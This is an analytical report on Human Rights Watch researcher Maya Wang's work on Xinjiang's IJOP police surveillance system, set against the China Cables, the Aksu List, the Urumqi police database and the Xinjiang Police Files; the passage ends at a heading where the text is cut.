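# Maya Wang's response to the China Cables and the Xinjiang Police Files

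## What Human Rights Watch knew about the surveillance system before the leaks, 2018 to May 2019

Maya Wang is a China specialist at Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses around the world. Its staff page lists her as associate director in the Asia division. As its senior China researcher, she wrote *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of a phone app that police use in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Two sets of leaked documents, the China Cables (November 2019) and the Xinjiang Police Files (May 2022), later let outsiders see the same surveillance from the government's side.

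About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Since May 2014 the Chinese government has run a "Strike Hard Campaign" there, which it presents as a fight against terrorism, citing violence such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. The campaign grew much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Officials sent people to political education camps, which held them without charge or trial and indoctrinated them. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch estimated that tens of thousands had gone into the camps since about April 2016, and by May 2019 it was citing estimates of up to one million. Scott Busby of the US State Department gave an estimate of at least 800,000 and possibly "a couple of million" in November 2018, according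 to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy on Uyghurs* (2019). The government at first denied that the camps existed, then described them as vocational training centres that people attended voluntarily.

### The first account, February 2018

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system that gathers information on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch first described it in a news release of 26 February 2018, *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. The release drew on interviews, reports by local officials and state media, and procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. Human Rights Watch classed the IJOP as predictive policing, the use of data to pick out people for police attention before any offence is known.

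The notices gave the most detail about the system's data sources. It collected data from cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, and from "wifi sniffers", which pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supplied number plates and identity card numbers. According to official reports, the IJOP also drew on health, banking, family planning and legal records, and on officials' notes from home visits. An Urumqi businessman showed Human Rights Watch a form he had to fill in for the IJOP in 2017, with questions about how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he had visited any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

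The IJOP in turn sent officials lists of names, which they were supposed to act on the same day. Two interviewees had watched the computer interface generate lists of people for the police to round up. One of them said the people listed were detained, investigated for an unknown length of time, and then sent to prison or political education. An official post on the messaging service WeChat supports their accounts, acknowledging that the authorities had used IJOP analysis before sending Uyghur officials suspected of disloyalty to a county "training center".

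By early 2018 there was decent evidence about what data the system collected and some about what happened to the people it flagged, but very little about how it chose them. Wang called the program a "black box". A village work team had written that the IJOP flagged people who let their phone bills lapse for no reason. A police researcher had described an alert for anyone whose fertiliser purchases jumped from 5 kilos to 15, but he was describing an unnamed data platform in one county, which may or may not have been the IJOP.

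### Taking the app apart

Human Rights Watch could learn more about the IJOP from the app that officials use to enter data into the system and receive orders from it. The organisation downloaded a copy in early 2018. Wang explained in *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), an interview published with her report, that the app was publicly available when Human Rights Watch was looking for information on the IJOP.

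Human Rights Watch first had to establish that the IJOP app was genuine. Every app carries a digital certificate that serves as its developer's signature. This app's certificate matched that of another app officially released by Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC), and the app also contained an HBFEC copyright notice, which together establish that HBFEC built it. Until 2017, HBFEC was wholly owned by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the IJOP. As evidence that the app was used in Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch relied on official media reports and on a person familiar with the app, who recognised the screenshots.

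Human Rights Watch's information security director sent Wang the Chinese phrases from the app's files. She could make out "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest", but could not tell how they were related. The organisation then brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, which spent ten days in late November 2018 reverse engineering the app, that is, examining its code to work out what it did. The Open Technology Fund, a programme financed by the US government, paid for the work.

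Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) explains in detail how the company examined the app. Cure53 worked from decompiled code, which is a finished program converted back into a form programmers can read. An Android app consists of "activities", each roughly one screen, and users normally have to log in to reach most of them. Cure53 rebuilt the app so that a typed command would open any activity directly, and supplied a version with English labels. It then read the code behind the screens to list the data each one sends or receives, and found fields that no screen displays. For instance, the form on people who stay abroad also transmits the reporting officer's identity and location.

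The team examined version 2.1.2.7762 of the app, published on 20 November 2017. They did not log in or contact its server, partly because they had no password and partly to avoid alerting its operators. As a result, some screens were blank or crashed, and the team could study those only through the code.

Wang explained what the Chinese text meant. She recalled that Cure53 could not read Chinese and she could not read code, and that a phrase often made sense only to someone who knew Xinjiang. One obscure term referred to people who had made the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, without state permission.

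Cure53 graded its 24 findings by how certain it was that each pointed to a human rights violation. It labelled three "Proven", one "Evident", fifteen "Assumed" and five "Unclear". The three proven findings concern the recording of blood type and political views, the checks on electricity use, and reports on suspicious tools. The report's introduction refers to four proven cases, which matches the labels only if the "Evident" finding is included. The evidence for most of the "Assumed" findings is stronger than the label suggests, because the data fields are in the code but Cure53 lacked the context in which officials use them.

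Human Rights Watch suspected that officers could use the app to scan books against a list of banned titles, but Cure53 found that nothing in the app used the relevant code. Cure53 also found no trace of the 26 sensitive countries from the businessman's form, though it thought they might be present as internal codes. The report at first mistakenly stated that the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++ to check identity photos. After the company's owner objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code was inoperable and corrected the text.

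### What the app asks officials to record

Human Rights Watch identified three main functions: collecting personal data, filing reports on anything suspicious, and carrying out "investigative missions", which are orders from the central IJOP to look into a particular person, vehicle or event.

Officials begin data collection by choosing their circumstances from a menu. They can be gathering information during a home visit, on the street, when registering someone for travel abroad, from a Xinjiang resident living elsewhere in China, or in a political education camp. By including the last option, HBFEC built the camps into the app as an ordinary place of work. The camps also appear in the menu of reasons why the system might have lost track of someone's identity card, where "subjected to political education" is listed with "gone on a tour" and "in hospital".

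Another page lists 36 "person types" for special attention, the last of which is "other". Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others are political, such as people who served sentences over the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families. Many have no obvious connection with religion or politics. These include people who have given up smartphones, seldom use their front door, have more children than the rules allow, or decline to take part in local government activities. The app also lists 51 network tools that officials must look out for, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, along with virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic.

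Human Rights Watch concluded from this breadth that the system collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, and that countering genuine terrorism is not a central goal. The first conclusion is well supported, since checks on petrol, electricity and phones make sense only if they cover the whole population. The stronger argument for the second is that most of the listed behaviour is lawful and has no clear link to violence. The organisation noted that only one form appears to use the word "terrorism", but this is weaker evidence. Its own account of the phone check for people returning late from abroad includes a menu option for "violent terrorism audio-visuals", and the person types include relatives of people who blew themselves up and people who know how to make explosives.

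The app also monitored the officials, logging their location when they submitted information, scoring them on completed tasks and letting superiors follow their progress. Much of their work was laborious, and the logic that Human Rights Watch could see was a simple rule to investigate if one condition was met. Wang described the system as intrusive but also "crude and labor-intensive".

### One resident, screen by screen

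The example below uses an invented person, Adil, to show the path of an order. Every field and rule in it comes from the report or from Cure53's analysis.

An official stops Adil, picks "on the streets" from the app's menu and enters his height, blood type and political affiliation. The IJOP links all of it to his national identity number. On the next page, the official has to say whether Adil belongs to one of the 36 person types.

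Some days later Adil borrows his brother's car and fills the tank. In July 2016 the authorities began to equip petrol stations to read number plates and check drivers' identity cards, so the IJOP can compare the buyer with the car's registered owner. Because Adil isn't the owner, the system alerts a nearby official. The official visits Adil, asks about the mismatch, and selects "borrowed" on a form where the other options are "bought or sold", "rental", "hired" and "other". The official then answers no to whether the incident is suspicious and whether it needs more investigation, and submits the form.

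Next, Adil's electricity use rises above what the system treats as normal. The alert gives the dates and the meter reading. The possible answers include new appliances, renovation, being a farmer, tools with "no reasonable domestic use", and "no explanation". The official decides whether to accept an innocent answer.

Then his sister opens a new phone account. Adil has done nothing, but having a relative with a new phone number puts him in one of thirteen categories of "problematic" individual. The app prompts the official to ask him why she got the number and to record his vehicle, his bank account, his family members and any of 51 listed network tools that he uses. Using WhatsApp is not a crime under Chinese law, but the official finds it on Adil's phone, records the account name, marks him as suspicious and recommends a police investigation.

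Regarding this form, Cure53 noted that the code does not show what happens to the report after headquarters receives it.

Suppose the IJOP does put Adil on a list. At a checkpoint, a "data door" reads his phone's identifiers without his knowledge, and the system matches him. The officer's screen shows one of three instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. Cure53 thought that headquarters sets the instruction, although officers may be able to edit it. In the code Cure53 printed for this form, if the section for immediate arrest is showing and the officer has not ticked its box, the app produces a message to report the arrest as made.

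### What the code could not show

Human Rights Watch had examined the app's interface, but wrote that the central system "remains largely a black box". Outsiders did not know how much electricity use counted as too much, how the IJOP weighed one flag against another, or whether it used any analysis more advanced than the simple rules visible in the app. It was also unclear whether the IJOP exchanged data with police systems elsewhere in China. One menu lets officials explain a missing identity card by noting that its owner has left Xinjiang, which suggests that the systems were not connected, since a connected IJOP would presumably have had that information. In February 2019 Human Rights Watch wrote to CETC and HBFEC to ask, among other things, how the IJOP identifies "problematic" people. It had received no reply when the report appeared.

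The code also doesn't show what police did in practice. Wang said, when she presented the report, that police were using "illegally gathered information about people's completely lawful behavior" against them. The report called for the IJOP's closure and for sanctions on senior officials. The app alone proves only that its makers designed it to collect such information. The evidence that people suffered as a result comes from interviews. A woman called Inzhu in the report said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone, and that the authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards. Alim, a former detainee, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release, and officers told him that they updated the list every day. These accounts closely match what the app's screens show, but the witnesses saw only the alarm or the arrest and could not know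 which database entry had caused it.

The app contained no totals of residents flagged, questioned or sent to the camps. The leaked IJOP bulletins provided numbers from inside the system six months later.

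## The China Cables, November 2019: what the documents said and how Wang read them

On 24 November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 17 media partners published six leaked documents as the China Cables. Four are short bulletins about the IJOP from June 2017. The longest is a nine-page manual for running the political education camps, dated November 2017. The sixth is a 2018 court document, written in Uyghur, about a man sentenced to ten years in prison for offences that included urging co-workers to pray and avoid pornography. The witnesses were his co-workers, and ICIJ's account does not connect his case to the IJOP.

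### Whether the documents are genuine

ICIJ received the documents through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, whom it does not name. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents who works for a US government contractor, told ICIJ that they were a "100%" match for the official templates he had seen. Adrian Zenz, a German scholar who studies the camps, also judged them authentic. According to ICIJ's *Xinjiang's Architect of Mass Detention*, five of the six documents carry the signature of Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* reports that two people who had seen Zhu's signature elsewhere recognised it.

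A forger could copy a template, and the two people who vouched for the signature are anonymous. The figures offer a little more support, because the bulletins break down their totals by prefecture (the level of government between region and county) and nearly all of these breakdowns add up exactly. The documents' agreement with the IJOP app is weaker evidence of authenticity than it might seem, because a forger could have used the findings on the app that Human Rights Watch published six months before the leak.

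The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Radio Free Asia's *Top US Diplomat Says China Document Leak Confirms 'Very Significant' Abuses* attributes the phrase to the ambassador, Liu Xiaoming. The embassy's statement, quoted by ICIJ, denied that any such orders existed and referred journalists to seven government white papers. It also claimed that trainees could go home regularly and their personal freedom was "fully guaranteed". It did not dispute any particular figure or order in the documents. The government had also long denied that the camps existed, so its blanket denial is weak evidence against the experts' checks.

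### The first two bulletins: people with ties abroad and closed accounts

The Xinjiang Party Committee Command, set up by the region's Communist Party committee, issued the bulletins, and Zhu added handwritten notes telling local party and security officials to act on them. The first of the four, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2*, is dated 16 June 2017.

It concerns 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Of these, 637 had entered China since June 2016, and the authorities had established that 75 were still there, including 26 Turkish citizens, 23 Australians, five Canadians and three Americans. A second list covers 4,341 people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates.

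Local officials had to check the people on both lists one by one. If they could not rule out terrorism, they had to deport anyone with a foreign nationality who had given up Chinese citizenship, and send anyone who had not given it up to "concentrated education and training", meaning the camps. Border officers had to arrest suspects from the second list as they entered China. ICIJ concluded that holding foreign nationals in the camps was "an explicit policy objective". That slightly overstates the policy, because the order to use the camps applied to people whom the authorities still regarded as Chinese citizens. But the bulletin shows that the authorities were willing to put people with foreign passports in the camps without evidence of a crime.

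The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9*, dated 21 June 2017, lists 4,122 people who had each used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. The English translation does not specify the kind of account, but the bulletin's heading, "Disconnect", suggests phone or internet accounts. One village work team had described similar alerts for lapsed phone bills, but the authorities applied this rule across the whole region.

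The same bulletin describes a campaign to stop people communicating with contacts abroad. According to the bulletin, network blocks, the removal of "harmful software" and "the adjustment of identification models" reduced the number who did so to fewer than ten a day. It also reports that 1,552 people were "shut down" under "9.13". The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions*, published by the University of British Columbia, treats Operation 9.13 as part of the IJOP's surveillance work. Local officials had to review everyone on both lists and report any detentions within three days.

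### Bulletin No. 14: one week in southern Xinjiang

The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week the IJOP sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to the camps, criminally detained 706 (3%) and put 2,096 (9%) under "preventative surveillance". They were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508 (23%). ICIJ reported the 706 as formal arrests, but in Chinese procedure criminal detention comes before arrest.

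The results differed a great deal between prefectures:

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Not yet detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | none listed | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 | 237 |
| Kezhou (Kizilsu) | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 | 290 |
| Total in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 (64%) | 706 | 5,508 |

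(The English translation puts the 825 people under Kashgar a second time. They must belong to Kezhou, which is otherwise missing from that list.)

The bulletin gives six reasons why checks had been difficult. Some people had moved away or left Xinjiang. Some had phones registered under another name, or used someone else's identity card. Others had died, but someone else was still using their documents. Officials could not identify some people at all, and public employees and university students were "difficult to handle". The command blamed these cases on a lack of local effort. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and told officials to keep looking for them.

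The bulletin has no category for people whom the authorities investigated and cleared. Its four outcomes leave 419 of the 24,412 people flagged unaccounted for, and some of those may have been cleared. But the gap could also be a clerical error, since the prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total. In Kashgar, the people the authorities sent to camps, put under surveillance or could not yet detain add up to exactly 16,354, the number the IJOP had flagged there, so on these figures Kashgar cleared no one that week.

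According to the bulletin, Zhu had inspected the IJOP's work in Kezhou on 19 June, and the region was then to send more data to the prefectures and follow up the results. The figures therefore describe the first week of a new push in the part of Xinjiang where most Uyghurs live. Multiplying them by 52 would not give a reliable annual total.

The bulletin also describes how officials were supposed to choose a punishment. The IJOP gave people one or more "tags". Prefectures had to weigh how harmful the tags were and then choose among criminal detention, the camps, holding people for interrogation, and "prevention and control". Belonging to a group in which many people had tags raised the risk level. Public employees had to write a guarantee if officials found no problem with them, and students could receive only "criticism and education".

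### Bulletin No. 20: the users of one app

Zapya (Kuai Ya in Chinese) is an app from the Beijing company DewMobile that sends files directly from one phone to another, which makes it popular where the internet is slow or unavailable. DewMobile also encourages users to download the Quran, according to ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App*. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), dated 29 June, gives the exact number of Uyghur users in Xinjiang since July 2016, 1,869,310, while press reports give figures from 1.8 million to almost 2 million. ICIJ puts the Uyghur population at nearly 11 million, so about one in six had used the app.

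The IJOP compared these users with groups that the authorities already considered dangerous. It found 40,557 people, or 2% of the users, who were in those groups and had "harmful tags". Most of them, 26,602, were "criminal detainees". They also included 3,925 "unauthorized imams" and 5,576 people associated with those imams. Only 32 had allegedly joined terrorist organisations such as the East Turkestan Islamic Movement.

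ICIJ's main story reports that the bulletin told officials to screen all of the nearly 2 million users for links to terrorist organisations. The IJOP did screen them all, but the order to investigate people "one by one" directly follows a breakdown of the 40,557 by prefecture, so it probably applies only to them. Even 40,557 is a very large number of people to investigate in three days, and anyone whom officials could not clear in that time had to go into "concentrated training".

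The bulletin does not explain how the authorities knew who used Zapya. ICIJ found no sign in the documents that DewMobile had helped the authorities, and the company did not answer ICIJ's questions. Having the app could be dangerous even for people who were not on a list of suspects. Le Monde, one of ICIJ's partners, reported that a computer scientist from Urumqi had twice spent 30 days in a detention centre for downloading it.

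### The manual and the IJOP

The manual is the Xinjiang Political and Legal Affairs Commission's *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers* (2017). It calls the people in the camps "students" and requires guard posts, video surveillance without blind spots and double locks on dormitory doors. It lets students leave temporarily only for illness or other special circumstances, and only with an escort. This contradicts the embassy's claim that trainees went home regularly.

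Two of its 25 points concern the IJOP. Under point 14, staff had to enter people's information into the system whenever they arrived at a camp or left it. Point 18 gave the IJOP a part in deciding who could leave. People who had spent at least a year in the camp and scored high enough for study, discipline and "ideological transformation" first went before the camp's evaluation team. Staff then checked the IJOP. If it showed no "new problems", the case went to county officials and then to the prefecture for a final decision. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Uyghur society, stresses in *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables* that release depended on human evaluators as well as on the system.

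Even then people did not go free but went on to three to six months of further training, and the police and other local bodies had to keep them in sight for a year. These rules fit the experience of Alim, the former detainee who set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release. They also help explain why the IJOP app has a menu option for collecting data in the camps.

The manual is better evidence of official policy than of conditions in the camps. It required weekly phone calls with relatives, but former detainees' accounts contradicted this. It also set a minimum stay of one year, but some people were released sooner.

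### Wang's comments

ICIJ consulted Wang as an expert on the IJOP, and the evidence she commented on bore directly on her own report. ICIJ also relied on Human Rights Watch's work to explain the system.

In ICIJ's main story, Wang argued that the IJOP did much more than pick people for detention, because it screened a whole population for behaviour and beliefs the government distrusted. "It's a background check mechanism," she said, with "the possibility of monitoring people everywhere". In the article on Zapya, she said that buying a car, or anything else that requires an official licence, adds a person's data to the IJOP, which filters residents "through the sieve of technology".

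In these remarks to ICIJ, Wang mostly explained what she already knew from the app and her earlier research. She did not discuss any of the bulletins' figures or claim that the leak had proved her right. The bulletins support her point about background checks. The best example is No. 20, in which the IJOP searched the records of 1.87 million people to find 40,557. The bulletins give less support to her point about cars and licences, because none of them describes that kind of data.

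The bulletins' main contribution was to show how many of the people flagged by the IJOP ended up in the camps and who gave the orders. ICIJ described the leak as "definitive confirmation" that the IJOP existed, though the police's own procurement notices had already left little doubt of that. ICIJ also presented the bulletins as the first evidence in the government's own words of a connection between mass surveillance and the camps. But Human Rights Watch had reported in February 2018 that some of the people the IJOP flagged ended up in the camps, and one of its sources was an official WeChat post.

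### Comparing the bulletins with the app

Some of the coverage mixed the two kinds of evidence. ICIJ's main story credited the details about height, blood type and electricity meters to Human Rights Watch's study of the app. But near the top it also said the China Cables revealed how the system gathered data through facial recognition cameras, although none of the four bulletins mentions such cameras. The leak did not confirm details that come only from the app or from Human Rights Watch's earlier research.

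| Finding | IJOP app | Bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| The IJOP sends names to local officials, who must report back | Orders and reply forms | Lists for each prefecture, some with three-day deadlines |
| Using ordinary phone software can bring suspicion | 51 network tools | Zapya |
| The authorities look for unofficial imams | One of 36 "person types" | 3,925 among Zapya users |
| The authorities track people with ties abroad | Forms on foreign travel and stays | Two lists, in No. 2 |
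| Officials send flagged people to the camps | Camps appear in menus, without names or numbers | 15,683 people in one week |
| Officials record height, blood type and unusual electricity use | Yes | No |
| The system scores officials on completed tasks | Yes | No |
| Totals of people flagged and detained | No | Yes |
| Tags carry different weights | No | Yes, but without the values |
| How the IJOP decides whom to flag | Only simple rules | Only the criteria for some lists |

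The most valuable agreement is about what happened after the IJOP flagged someone. Cure53 had graded its finding on headquarters' messages about investigations and arrests as only "Assumed". Bulletin No. 14 shows headquarters sending out thousands of names and local authorities reporting back thousands of detentions. This doesn't prove that every order was sent through the app, which the bulletins never mention, but it gives the obvious reading of the app's forms much stronger support.

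However, the bulletins add no evidence about everyday data collection. The claim that officials investigated people for using too much electricity is still based on the app and interviews.

### How far the IJOP is artificial intelligence

Mulvenon, who had helped to authenticate the documents, told ICIJ that the system was a "cybernetic brain", and argued that it used machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without explicit rules) in place of human judgment. ICIJ adopted much of this language and reported in its main story that the IJOP uses artificial intelligence to produce lists of suspects. The same story described the algorithm behind those lists as "as-yet-unknown".

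The bulletins support part of Mulvenon's account, his description of the IJOP as a "command and control" platform. They show a central office issuing lists and deadlines, then criticising local officials for poor work.

The evidence for machine learning is much weaker. An ordinary database search could have produced the lists in Bulletins No. 2, 9 and 20. Finding people who closed three accounts, for example, only requires counting. The rules that Human Rights Watch saw in the app were just as simple. Two phrases in the bulletins might point to something more advanced. The "identification models" in No. 9 appear alongside network blocks, so they may have been filters for internet traffic. A machine could have learned the "harmful weights" in No. 14 from data, but a police officer could equally have written them down in a table. The central system may well have used machine learning in 2017,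 but neither the app nor the leak proves it.

The documents also show that officials still had to use their own judgment alongside the IJOP. They had to visit homes, question people and choose between several measures. The share of flagged people sent to the camps ranged from 28% in Kezhou to 75% in Hotan. The prefectures may have received different kinds of suspects, but local decisions probably account for some of the difference. Officials had little room to clear people because they had to detain anyone they could not rule out as a terrorist, often within three days. That rule would have filled the camps even if clerks had drawn up the lists by hand.

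Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian, ICIJ's lead reporter on the leak, made a related point in The Diplomat's *What the China Cables Tell Us About Xinjiang* (2019). She compared the IJOP to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and argued that a system built on this idea is bound to name innocent people. She added that in Xinjiang a one-party state also decides what counts as a crime. The bulletins give the number of people officials detained but not how many of them had planned any violence, so no one can use them to measure the IJOP's error rate.

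## From the Aksu List to the Xinjiang Police Files, 2020 to 2022

The China Cables bulletins contain totals but no names. Over the next two and a half years, outsiders obtained lists of individual detainees, police reports and photographs. Some of these records link a specific piece of data to a specific person's detention, which neither the app nor the bulletins could do.

### The Aksu List

In August 2020 Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which an anonymous source in Xinjiang had supplied in late 2018. Human Rights Watch published its analysis that December as *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims*. The spreadsheet names over 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture, about half of them women, whom officials sent to political education camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. It gives the date and reason for each detention, the batch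 in which the IJOP flagged the person, and why it did so, usually in a sentence or two.

Human Rights Watch checked the list in several ways, with uneven results. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers in the file, 14 led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Only two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched entries on an official website of blacklisted people. A search for court verdicts on 20 people whose crimes were listed found none, but the verdict database is far from complete, so this is weak evidence against the list. The same source had also sent recordings whose embedded coordinates placed them inside a building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already identified as a camp.

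Human Rights Watch made its most convincing check of the list by phone. According to the list, the IJOP flagged a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached Ms. T's sister, who said that police had interrogated Ms. T at about the time of the recorded detention, and had asked about the sister in particular because she lived abroad. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believed this was forced labour.

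Unlike the cases in the 2019 report, this one links a detention to a known database entry, and someone outside China confirmed part of the story.

The IJOP flagged most people on the list for their relationships or communications, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone the authorities suspected. Other reasons resemble the criteria in the app, such as using Zapya, Skype or a VPN, having a phone registered to someone else, or "switching off their phone repeatedly". Some reasons date back decades. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. One woman had visited Kashgar once and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013.

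The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of the detentions. Roughly four in five of these people were related to someone who had shared banned material or been detained on such grounds. The rest had downloaded or shared material themselves. The list contains no accusation that any of them committed or planned violence.

### A fig leaf, or a faster way to detain people

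Wang said that predictive policing platforms were "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. In the same release she said that technology was turbocharging the repression. These claims differ, since the first implies that the platforms only hide what the police would have done anyway. The list offers some support for both. A village official would not have noticed four phone calls and timed them to the second, but the authorities hardly needed an algorithm to detain a man for not paying rent on his land or to distrust people for being young.

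The better evidence for the fig leaf claim comes from an official who had worked with the IJOP and spoke to Human Rights Watch in mid-2019. The official said the first people arrested had spread terrorism videos, sent or received money for the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, or taken part in riots. Then the authorities set arrest quotas, and officials "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism.

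Officials later became less willing to mark people as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, and fill in the form. The official said nobody could finish all the checks if they took them seriously. This is one person's account, but it fits the heavy workload that Human Rights Watch had inferred from the app. An official in Xinjiang also took screenshots of the app showing real data and alerts, which Cure53 had been unable to see.

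Human Rights Watch also found that officials were using the IJOP in new ways. Government reports described officials using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. A notice from Xinjiang's commerce department described identity checks and cameras in every second-hand car trading hall, and Human Rights Watch reported that the IJOP was connected to the resulting databases. This connection supports what Wang had told ICIJ about car purchases a year earlier, which could not be confirmed from the bulletins. CETC, the company behind the IJOP, had also built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, according to a procurement document from January 2020. It was unclear how the authorities there used it.

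### The Urumqi police database

In January 2021 The Intercept's *Revealed* described a police database from Urumqi with nearly 250 million rows. The database contains reports on individual investigations, so it shows what officers did after the IJOP sent them an order, which the police called a "push".

One push concerned a WeChat group called "Travelers", in which a relative of a supposed extremist had found an offer of free travel. The order noted that the group had over 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners, and told police to investigate. Officers in one precinct rounded up a Uyghur man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior" and that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and arranged for an official to watch his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited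 another couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier.

Wang told The Intercept that the case showed "muddled thinking", with people "being jailed for nothing". Police did not jail this man, but they sent the couple to a camp. His case also shows that a person the police considered harmless could stay under surveillance. Bulletin No. 14 had no category for such people.

The database is also much better evidence of everyday data collection than the bulletins. Police at checkpoints made people plug their phones into devices known as "anti-terrorism swords", which copied contacts and messages and compared the phone's files with a list of banned material. The data then went into the IJOP. In Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, police searched 2,057 people this way in one week of April 2018, ran facial recognition on 935, and reported no suspects. Other police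 reports record complaints from residents whose phones officers had checked three times in one night.

*China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights*, which Human Rights Watch published in May 2023, used the database to study the phone searches. It reported that police used a master list of 50,000 files that they considered "violent and terrorist", and that they searched 1.2 million phones in Urumqi nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. Human Rights Watch found over 1,000 files from the list on the phones of about 1,400 people, or roughly one person for every 860 phones searched. Wang, by then acting China director, said that merely storing the Quran on a phone could lead to an interrogation. The number of matches is strikingly low, but it does not show how many of the 1,400 people the police detained.

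### Where the Xinjiang Police Files came from

The largest of these leaks to deal directly with the camps came out on 24 May 2022. An anonymous hacker had broken into police computers in Konasheher county, Kashgar prefecture, and Tekes county, Ili prefecture, and given the files to Adrian Zenz, who had also judged the China Cables authentic. Zenz shared them with 14 news organisations, including ICIJ. Zenz (2022) wrote in *The Xinjiang Police Files* that the hacker acted alone and set no conditions, and that he himself had no part in obtaining or decrypting the material. The tens of thousands of files, which date from the 2000s to the end of 2018, include officials' speeches, instructions for camp police, spreadsheets of residents and thousands of photographs.

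Zenz compared the files with one another and with outside records. Official reports confirm the meetings where two of the leaked speeches were given. When he sorted the photographs by time and place, pictures from the same session had the same walls, doors and bars in the background. He also matched 209 identity numbers from the photographs with numbers from other sources. Of these matches, 195 came from an earlier leak that Zenz had obtained himself, which makes them weaker support, but he argues that a forger would probably have used many more numbers that were already public.

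Zenz acknowledges that someone could have forged documents from published evidence to discredit research on Xinjiang. His main answer is that, in his view, only the Chinese government could have produced so much private material, including hundreds of portraits of police officers.

Checks by other people matter more here because Zenz both received the files and was their main interpreter. Der Spiegel, one of the news organisations, matched a photograph from the Tekes detention centre with satellite images. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs abroad in shock after finding relatives listed in leaked police files* reports that Rabigul Haji Muhammed, a doctoral student in Turkey, found a former classmate in the files. A spokesperson for the UN human rights office said that the office could not verify the material but that it "corresponds with our concerns", according to Manila Bulletin's *Xi speaks with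 UN rights chief as Xinjiang row rages* (2022).

### The photographs and the number of detainees

The files contain 5,074 photographs that police took of people at police stations or detention centres between January and July 2018. Not all of the people shown were detainees. Zenz could confirm from the spreadsheets that the authorities had interned or imprisoned 2,884 of them, including 15 minors. The others include families with small children, and he links the photo sessions to a government campaign to collect biometric data from much of the population.

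Darren Byler, the anthropologist who had examined the China Cables, told The World (2022) that the eyes are in the same position in every picture, which indicates that the police used the pictures for facial recognition. China Digital Times (2022) reported that the BBC also suggested the pictures may have been meant for a facial recognition database, because the police used similar file names for photographs of detainees and of people still living at home. Both explanations are plausible, but neither establishes that the pictures went into the IJOP.

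To estimate the number of detainees, Zenz's team wrote a program that collected personal details from 454 spreadsheets. It found 184,803 adults from Konasheher's ethnic minorities. The spreadsheets had at least one sign of internment, such as a detention date or the name of a camp, for 23,447 of them (12.7%), and at least two for 22,762 (12.3%). The count includes people in prisons and police detention centres as well as camps, and covers records from 2017 and 2018, so the authorities may not have held all these people at the same time. Zenz warns that the program wrongly counted some people and missed others. But requiring a second sign of internment barely changes the result, which suggests that stray entries did not inflate it much.

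### What the files add about the IJOP

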